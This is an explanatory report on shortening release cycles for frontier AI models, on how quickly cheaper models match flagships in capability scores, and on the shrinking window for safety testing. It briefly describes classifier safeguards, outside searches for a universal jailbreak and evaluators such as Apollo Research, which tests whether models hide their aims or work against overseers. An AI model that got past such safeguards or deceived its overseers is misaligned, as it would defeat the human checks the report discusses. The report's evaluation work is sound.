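# Shorter release cycles for frontier AI models: how fast mid-tier models match flagships, and the time left for safety testing

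## Model tiers, release cycles and pre-deployment tests

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and most are large language models. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Most sell several models at different prices. The flagship is a company's most capable model and usually its most expensive. Mid-tier models cost less and often answer faster, and the cheapest models are used for simple, high-volume tasks. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities and bad behavior, and often lets a few outside organizations test it too.

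By 2026, there was little time for these tests. New models followed one another within weeks, and a mid-tier model often nearly matched its company's flagship just as quickly.

### What the tiers are called

Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Anthropic's range runs from Haiku at the bottom through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, and OpenAI's from Luna through Sol to Astra. The software developer Willison (2026) lists both companies' prices as of 22 September 2026 in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...*. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, gives standard prices from November for two of Google's models.

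| Company | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |

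A product name is a poor guide to a model's tier. Opus was the best Claude model on general sale until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic put Fable 5 above it. Opus 4.8, then twelve days old, became a second-tier model without changing. The same thing happened at OpenAI. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 26 June, describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced model and Luna as the cheap one. Ten weeks later the company released GPT-6 Astra, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports, and the next Sol went on sale at a fifth of Astra's price. Treating "Opus" or "Sol" as a single tier throughout 2026 therefore means comparing a flagship with a mid-tier model.

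Google's tiers are even harder to tell from the names. Up to the Gemini 3 generation, Flash was the cheap line and Pro the top line. The Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements. Google Cloud's *Google models* lists Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon and Argon, and labels all but Hydrogen "frontier model". The order of the elements in the periodic table doesn't show the tier, since Carbon costs more than Neon, so readers have to work it out from prices and scores.

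Developers don't always release the flagship first. In the summer of 2026, Google released new Flash models while Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, was still in testing, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*. The only Pro model on sale to compare with the new Flash models was from an earlier version.

### Fable and Mythos: one model in two configurations

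Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at breaking into computers for general sale, so in April 2026 it gave the model to a small group of organisations that defend important software, in a programme named Project Glasswing. The successor came out in June under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, the numbers set during training, according to their system card (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it.

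The extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and work on building frontier models. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 and the user is notified. Developers using the model's programming interface get a refusal by default but can opt in to the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post that fewer than 5% of sessions involve such a switch.

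Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers are not triggered, but on hacking tasks it scores about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is answering. A cheaper model could therefore match Fable 5 at hacking on the day of its launch, even if no one had made any progress. The useful comparison for dangerous abilities is with Mythos 5. In the system card, Anthropic marks which of the two configurations it used for each test.

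Anthropic kept the split in its next version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Google similarly uses an allowlist to restrict access to the "for cyber" versions of Neon and Carbon.

Even a firm launch date can mislead, because a model may be withdrawn after release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after an export-control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and restored customers' access to Fable 5 three weeks later, on 1 July. The new flagship was therefore not on sale for much of its first month.

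### From the end of training to release

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, or snapshots in Anthropic's terminology. Testing can begin on these copies before training ends. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots, then bases its final judgement on the release candidates and the trend it saw during training.

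That judgement rests on several kinds of evidence. Automated evaluations are sets of tasks that a program runs and marks. In uplift trials, people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without the model's help. Red teams try to make the model misbehave or get round its safeguards. Anthropic's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model changes the company's view of the risk.

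Developers also test safeguards separately. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the classifiers that works on nearly any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". Anthropic said it had set the classifiers to catch too much, including harmless questions, so that it could launch sooner, and that it planned to narrow them afterwards.

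A model's release can come in steps. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview and promised general access later. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new top model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September as "rolling out soon", then announced general access on 13 October. Confusing the two dates gives an error of 13 days, which is large when the intervals being measured are a few weeks long. The error affects both the release gap (the time from one model's release to the next) and the testing window (the time a tester has the model before the public does).

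The developer publishes a system card with the model, a document that reports its tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, alignment (whether the model acts as its makers intend) and ordinary benchmarks. Google's equivalent is the model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* defines as a simple, structured overview of how the company designed and evaluated a model. Argon's model card is dated 13 October, the day of general access, not the day of the announcement.

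Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, which cover all its models together and do not appear with every release. It publishes a system card for each major model, which explains how that model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new analysis if a model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

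System cards record judgements as well as scores, and some of those judgements are close. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but added that this was much less clear than for earlier models. Another week of testing might change a conclusion this close to the threshold. Anthropic also revised the Mythos 5 card two days after launch, partly to correct errors and partly because it had already changed how one of the safeguards worked.

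### Who does the testing

The developer does most of the pre-deployment testing. Anthropic states in the card that it ran the majority of the evaluations itself, and no outsider has comparable access to unfinished models. Anthropic also gives external evaluators different versions of the model, including some without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Testers need these versions to learn what the model can do, because a model that refuses to discuss a weapon can look as if it knows nothing about it.

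The external evaluators that matter most here include METR, a nonprofit in California that measures how long and how difficult a task a model can carry out by itself. METR examined whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model is well short of that. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing whether a model will hide its aims or work against the people overseeing it. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in safeguards.

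The American government's centre is part of the Department of Commerce. In 2026 it was renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its independence is in some doubt, since officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November.

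### How often new models come out

ARK Invest, an investment firm, has reported that the median gap between OpenAI's releases fell from 170.5 days in 2023 to 84.5 in 2024, 58 in 2025 and 49 in 2026. ARK sells funds that bet on fast technological change, so it has a financial interest in the trend. A larger weakness is that the medians seem to be based on few releases.

The first and last figures in the series, for 2023 and 2026, probably rest on two and three gaps between releases. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023. The gaps are 104 and 237 days, and their median is 170.5. For 2026, the research group Epoch AI dates GPT-5.2 to 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 to 5 March and GPT-5.5 to 23 April. Those gaps are 56, 28 and 49 days, and their median is 49.

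The 2026 figure also changes when later releases are included. With the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the five gaps have a median of 56 days, almost the same as in 2025. OpenAI clearly releases models much more often than it did in 2023, but the evidence that it was still speeding up in 2026 is weak.

Other counts give different results. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tracks how many models each of five companies released over the previous four quarters, excluding minor updates. As of June 2026, the count was six for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google, two for DeepSeek and none for Meta. Since early 2023, Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while the other three showed no steady acceleration. Five releases a year is one every 73 days, about 50% longer than ARK's figure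 of 49 days. The figures differ because the two counts define a release differently and cover different months.

SwiftAlerts was testing a suggestion by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that companies whose AI helps to build its successor can be expected to release models faster and faster. The count fits that idea, but SwiftAlerts concedes that it would look the same if the two companies just had more money or had decided to release more often. The count is also out of date, because Google had begun to catch up in the spring and by 18 November had released four models in seven weeks.

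Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, pools seven companies and gets more dramatic numbers, with an average of 38 days between flagship releases in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of the difference comes from pooling. Twenty-three releases from seven companies in half a year come to about one per company every 55 days. A government institute that has to test every company's models does face a new release every eight days on average, but no single developer releases flagships that often. The investor Tunguz, who also counts the major companies' releases by month, finds no upward trend since November 2025. Both results can be true if most of the increase in release frequency happened before then.

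Another approach is to measure how long the top model keeps its lead. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability fitted to scores on many benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models held first place between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The length of a lead reflects competition as much as speed, because leads get shorter when more companies reach the frontier, even if no company works faster.

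Epoch also counts any rise in the top estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, and warns that some leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, had an ECI of 161.3. It kept the lead when Fable 5 arrived on 9 June with 161.0, although the 0.3-point gap was much smaller than the uncertainty of several points in each score. On another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5 immediately took first place and still held it in mid-July, after four companies had launched strong models within eight days (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

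### Why the number of releases is not the amount of progress

Model releases vary widely in how much they change. Gemini 4 Neon was the last of four models Google released in seven weeks. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Carbon. Customers mainly gained a shorter wait and a price about 17% lower per task.

The ECI gives a rough idea of the typical gain when a new model takes the lead. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it rises by a little under two points in seven weeks. The uncertainty in a single model's score is much larger, with a range of about 155 to 166 for Opus 4.8, so the typical gain from one leader to the next is smaller than the uncertainty about either model. If leaders change more often but the yearly rise stays the same, the average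 gain will be smaller.

Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. In a study of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI interpolated daily values between successive record-holders, because a higher rate of releases otherwise "mechanically looks like faster progress". To avoid the same problem, Tunguz counted only gains of three points or more on the Artificial Analysis index. These gains came about three and a half months apart, twice as long as a model usually holds the top score on the ECI.

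Large jumps still happen. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts the top ECI score at 174 after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 161 in June. Epoch refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, so a few of those thirteen points may come from the refitting, but the rise is close to what the earlier trend would have produced in a year. A tester who knows only that another model is due in seven weeks cannot tell whether its gain will be closer to Neon's or Fable 5.2's. Release gaps show how often the tests have to be repeated, but not how much there will be to find each time.

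### Two clocks

Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.1 and at two-fifths of its price. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, described Opus 5.5 as having "the intelligence of Fable 5.1". This is the seller's claim and would need to be tested. If the claim is right, the best abilities Anthropic had on general sale at the start of September were available for much less money by the end of the month, and many more people could afford to use them at length, for good or bad purposes. The cheaper model may also lack safeguards that the flagship's safety case relied on.

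Two periods matter here. The first is the time from a flagship's release until the same company sells a cheaper model that matches it. The second is the number of days testers have with a new model before the public gets it. When the first period is down to a few weeks, how much testing can the cheaper model get, and how much does it need?

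## How to measure the delay between a flagship and the mid-tier model that matches it

The catch-up delay is the time from a flagship's release to the release of the first mid-tier model at parity with it, meaning that their scores are equal within a set margin. Measuring the delay requires choosing a measure of capability, a margin and a rule for which dates count as releases, then computing the delay and stating its uncertainty. Researchers should make the three choices before seeing the results, because once they know the scores, they can usually find a margin or date that gives the answer they hoped for.

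Each choice can change the measured delay by months. The best evidence of this comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers have used different methods to measure how far these models trail the best closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. Estimates of the delay within one company's range rely on far fewer models, so it makes sense to try the methods on open-weight models first.

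### Choosing a measure of capability

The simplest measure is a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score from 0 to 100%. Anyone can check it, and testers can choose one that covers the ability they care about, such as hacking. But a benchmark separates models well only if they are near its level of difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test detects small differences near that level and almost none elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely lets the test cover more models, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, which means that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer tells them apart. A single benchmark is therefore unlikely to work for the whole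 of 2024 to 2026.

The ECI gets round this by joining many benchmarks together, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI describes. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, although Epoch alone owns the index. Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

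expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all three sets of values at once, choosing those that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can put all the benchmarks on one scale, so even two models with no benchmark in common can have comparable scores.

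Only differences on this scale are meaningful. The expected scores stay the same if you add ten to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete by itself.

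One overall score may not be enough to measure the delay, because a mid-tier model could match a flagship at coding and trail it in science. Epoch AI found that models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, but the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. A model well below parity overall could therefore still equal the flagship in a dangerous ability. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, and testers concerned about a particular danger should use the closest of these alongside the ECI.

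The index is also likely to give a mid-tier model a less certain score than the flagship. Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a score, and it tests frontier models first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes coverage of smaller models as "spottier".

Human-preference ratings are the main alternative. On the LM Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. These ratings have no maximum, so they can't saturate as benchmarks do, and there is no answer key that could leak into training data. The difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one model's answer beats the other's. But people also vote for length and layout, and they may not notice that a well-written answer is wrong.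 I would put little weight on these ratings for measuring catch-up in dangerous abilities. Epoch leaves them out of the ECI because its curves need scores between 0 and 1.

### Setting the margin and the dates

The frontier gains about 14 ECI points a year, or one point every 26 days. A margin of two points therefore equals more than seven weeks of progress, about as long as a new leader usually holds first place. That margin is still smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is several points.

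Some analysts use a statistical test instead of a fixed number of points. For its May 2026 study of open-weight models, Epoch AI drew many random sets of the existing benchmark scores, allowing repeats within a set, and refitted the index to each one. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it outscored an older leader in at least 5% of the refits. Comparing the two models within the same refit is sensible because it cancels out errors that affect both.

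This rule is weak because a model with little data passes more easily. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has an ECI of 143.8, but its 90% interval extends up to 157.8. It could therefore pass as the equal of GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155.1 and came out eleven weeks later. Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are equal. A lenient rule does little harm if parity only triggers more tests, but it makes catch-up look faster than it is. A fixed margin, with a minimum amount of data for both models, is better for measuring speed.

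The delay also depends on which date is used for each model, and the rule for choosing it must be the same for both models. Epoch's data list 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, 117 days later. For questions about misuse by the public, the natural choice is the date of general access, which for an open-weight model is the day its parameters became available for download. Companies also use models internally before release, so a delay between public dates is weak evidence of when the abilities first existed.

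### Three ways to compute the delay

Write S for a model's score, t for its release date and m for the margin.

Forward delay = t(first cheaper model with a score of at least S(flagship) − m) − t(flagship)

Backward delay = t(cheaper model) − t(first flagship with a score of at least S(cheaper model))

Gap-based delay = (S(current frontier) − S(cheaper model)) ÷ the frontier's gain per year

The forward delay is the catch-up delay defined above, measured from a flagship's release to the release of the first model that matches it. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the first open-weight model to reach 150 is GLM-5.1, by the Chinese company Z.ai, released on 7 April 2026, 243 days later. If a score within two points counts as a match, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5 on 27 January 2026, after 173 days. In the earlier fit of the index that Epoch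 used for its May study, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, so the first match without a margin was Kimi K2.6, released thirteen days after GLM-5.1.

The backward delay is measured back from the cheaper model to the time when the frontier first reached its level. To add a margin, it can instead be measured back to the first flagship that scored more than m points above the cheaper model. The gap-based delay converts the difference in points into time, assuming the frontier keeps rising at a steady rate. A new flagship affects the two measures differently. When Claude Fable 5 raised the frontier in Epoch's table by 0.8 points in June 2026, the gap-based delay of every open-weight model immediately grew by 20 days, while their backward delays stayed the same.

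Estimates of the delay can differ widely, as they do for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released on 16 June 2026 and has an ECI of 152.0. The row for the Artificial Analysis index uses the match identified in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the other rows are derived from Epoch's table.

| Calculation for GLM-5.2 | Comparison model | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backward, ECI, no margin | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days |
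| Backward, ECI, margin of 2 points | GPT-5.2 Pro | 187 days |
| Backward, ECI, margin of 3.1 points | GPT-5.3 Codex | 131 days |
| Backward, Artificial Analysis index, no margin | GPT-5.4 | 103 days |
| Gap-based, ECI, 14 points a year | Claude Fable 5 | 273 days |

The frontier rises in steps, so a small change in the margin can change the measured delay considerably. Margins of 2 and 3 points both give 187 days, but a margin of 3.1 shortens the delay by eight weeks because GPT-5.2 Pro then falls inside it. The choice of index matters even more. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest gap in yaroslavvb's series, at 2.2 months, but the same definition applied to the ECI puts it 260 days behind, or eight and a half months.

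### Flagships without a match

Forward delays are unknown for flagships that no mid-tier model has matched yet. Leaving these flagships out makes the average delay too short, because those that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing. The bias is worst for recent models. A flagship released 21 days ago can enter the sample only if it was matched within 21 days, so the newest flagships will seem to have been matched fastest even if the pace hasn't changed.

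In Epoch's table, eight models from GPT-5 to Fable 5 set a new record on the ECI. By 30 June 2026, open-weight models had reached the scores of only two of them, with no margin allowed. They reached GPT-5's score after 243 days and GPT-5 Pro's after 182, an average of 212.5 days. That average excludes the six models still unmatched by that date. Gemini 3 Pro had already gone unmatched for 224 days, GPT-5.2 Pro for 201, and the other four for between 21 and 145.

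Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps the unfinished waits. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

share still without a match after time t = product of (1 − d/n) over all match times up to t

At each match time, n is the number of flagships observed unmatched up to that time, and d is the number matched at that time. In the example, four flagships had gone at least 182 days without a match, and a mid-tier model matched one of them on that day, which leaves three quarters unmatched. At 243 days only GPT-5 was still under observation, and a mid-tier model matched it that day. The median delay is therefore 243 days, a month longer than the average of the completed delays.

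Two matches are far too few for a firm estimate, and these two aren't independent, since GLM-5.1 supplied both. The method also assumes that the newer flagships will remain unmatched for about as long as the older ones did from the same age, which is false if catch-up is speeding up. A simple check is to compare, from one year to the next, the share of flagships matched within, say, 90 days of release, counting only those at least 90 days old.

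Backward delays avoid the missing matches, because a cheaper model that trails the frontier can always be compared with an older flagship. But while a short backward delay in June shows that the newest cheap model performs as well as a recent flagship, it doesn't show how long it will take a cheaper model to match June's flagship.

### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated four months and 8 points for the period from 1 January to 28 May. Epoch had changed its method, so the higher figures may not mean the gap widened. The October study covered the period since January 2023 and averaged the delay over levels of capability, while the May study averaged it over days. Averaging over levels leaves out those that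 no open model had yet reached, which creates the same bias as dropping flagships without a match. The gap also varied widely during the period covered by the October average. In mid-2024, Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

The May figures put the lag at four months, but the 8-point gap equals nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Most of the difference comes from the statistical margin. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the older leader's, the lag rose from four months to six. The rest is within the uncertainty, since the interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to six to nine and a half months. Six to seven months is the better figure for how long the open model takes to reach the same estimated score. After four months, the data can no longer rule out that it has caught up.

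The rate of 14 points a year has held only since reasoning models arrived. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so dividing a gap from 2023 by 14 would greatly underestimate the delay.

On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds recent gaps of only about 2 to 3.5 months. This is partly because the series includes an open model only on the day it sets a new record among open models, when the gap is smallest. After that, the backward delay grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Epoch's daily average includes the days between records, so it is the right measure for what the public can download on an ordinary day.

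Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models for a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch assumed the card could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters if the parameters were compressed. It fitted one trend line to these models and another to the frontier, then measured the average lag between the lines. This was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena. On LM Arena the small models were improving faster, by 125 rating points a year against 80 for the frontier, so the average overstates the lag at the end of the period.

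For hacking, different tests give fairly similar lags. An October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on the hacking index. An early version of that index, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write code that exploits a known type of weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, a lag of four months, and with Claude Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, a lag of seven months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

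The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research compared the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete and found that open models were 5.7 months behind the best closed model. The length of these tasks had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

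### Why a gap in published papers is not a delay

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the language models tested in 18,574 academic papers were from the best ones available at the time. Part of its data compares models from the same company, which is closer to the question here. For 4,014 papers, the company already had a stronger model in the same family, released within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two was 12.63 ECI points.

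It would be a mistake to convert the audit's median gap into a delay, which would be almost eleven months at 14 points a year. The audit counts each paper separately, so a pair of models that many academics used counts many times. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both from 2023, so the median mostly describes that one old pair. The median also can't be zero or negative, because Gringras and Salahshoor included only papers where the other model scored higher, which excludes any cheap model that had already matched its flagship.

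The result also depends on a one-day difference in GPT-4's release date. The data set lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as released exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, just outside the limit. Correcting the date lowers the median to 8.54 points, although the number of papers barely changes. Presumably most of them then pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with the weaker June version of GPT-4. The audit is good evidence that academics often test a company's weaker models, but estimating a catch-up delay would require counting each flagship once and following it until a cheaper model matched it.

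### Uncertainty and common errors

Errors in the scores carry over into the delay. The 90% interval for GLM-5.2's score runs from 150.2 to 154.0, and its backward delay is 252 days at the bottom of that range and 187 at the top. Both delays are calculated as if the flagships' scores were exact. A better method is to repeat the whole calculation in every refit of the index and report the spread of the delays, along with the result for at least two margins. When the delay is only a few weeks, a one-point error in a score can change it by as much as its full length.

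Chance can also make the measured delay too short. If a company releases several mid-tier models that perform slightly worse than the flagship, the first to match its score will often be one whose own score came out a little too high. Requiring the model to match the flagship on a second set of tests reduces this bias.

Saturated benchmarks make different models look equal. If scores follow a logistic curve, a one-point difference near 95% represents about five times as large a difference in capability as one near 50%. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that, in a panel of 34 models, the five best at coding were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a test of scientific reasoning. A delay that is short on old tests and long on new, harder ones is a sign that saturation has distorted the measurement.

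Developers can also tune a model to the tests, and small models may gain more from this than large ones. Comparing results on public and private benchmarks can reveal such tuning, since developers can't easily train for questions they have never seen. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Tuning may not explain all of this difference. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores, and outside hosting services sometimes run open models badly. Both would make the private gap look too large. The same comparison is worth making between a mid-tier model and its flagship, although one company probably tunes both models in similar ways.

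Unequal settings are harder to spot because they often go unreported. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, so a cheap model with a large budget could seem to match a flagship with a small one. If a model has clearly different scores on the same benchmark in two tables, the settings are the first thing to check. In a fair comparison, both models get the same tools, number of attempts and budget, or else each is reported at its best.

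The last error comes from the tables that companies publish with a new model. A company chooses which benchmarks to show and has a reason to pick those where its cheaper model comes closest to the flagship. Amin notes that most frontier scores come from the developers themselves and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. Epoch limits the problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards that publish every result. Warning signs are a benchmark that appears in the flagship's table but not the cheaper model's, or a match that disappears once outside scores arrive. When the catch-up delay is only a few weeks, outside scores may not exist yet when a company claims parity, so the first estimate should be dated and then repeated once those scores are available.

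## The delays found in Claude, GPT and Gemini models, 2024 to 2026

Since November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have generally brought a cheaper model close to their flagship within three months, and in one case within six days. The table below lists thirteen pairs in order of the first model's release. "Matched" means the cheaper model scored at least as high on most of the tests shown. "Close" means a split result, a gap of less than five points or, for two pairs, the company's own description. "Behind" means a gap of five points or more.

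Most of the scores come from the companies. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is especially useful because it compares several Claude models side by side. For the Sol models, the table gives only gaps on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (the "AA index"), taken from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The dates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mark the first limited release, so a count from general access would start later.

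GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench test programming, OSWorld-Verified tests the use of desktop software, and AutomationBench tests multi-step business workflows. GDPval-AA covers professional work, and FrontierMath Tier 4 covers research-level mathematics.

| Flagship | Cheaper model | Days | Scores (flagship, then cheaper model) | Verdict |
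| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024 | 108 | GPQA Diamond 50.4, 59.4; HumanEval 84.9, 92.0 | Matched |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash, 17 Dec 2025 | 29 | GPQA Diamond 91.9, 90.4; SWE-bench Verified 76.2, 78.0 | Close |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 Feb 2026 | 85 | SWE-bench Verified 80.9, 79.6; OSWorld-Verified 66.3, 72.5 | Close |
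| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 Feb 2026 | 12 | SWE-bench Verified 80.8, 79.6; OSWorld-Verified 72.7, 72.5 | Close |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 26 Jun 2026 | 64 | "Competitive", according to OpenAI | Close |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, 30 Jun 2026 | 33 | "Close", according to Anthropic | Close |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 Jul 2026 | 45 | AA index 62.1, 63.1; Terminal-Bench 4.0 44.5, 52.6; FrontierMath Tier 4 87.8, 73.2 | Matched |
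| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 Jun 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, 22 Sep 2026 | 88 | AA index: 1 point higher | Matched |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 Sep 2026 | 21 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 55.8, 66.4; AutomationBench 31.4, 40 | Matched |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, 22 Sep 2026 | 19 | AA index: 5 points lower | Behind |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 Sep 2026 | 26 | AA index: 1 point lower | Close |
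| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 Sep 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 Sep 2026 | 6 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 66.4, 70.6; GDPval-AA: 2 points lower | Close |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 Sep 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5, 7 Oct 2026 | 9 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 70.6, 39.2 | Behind |

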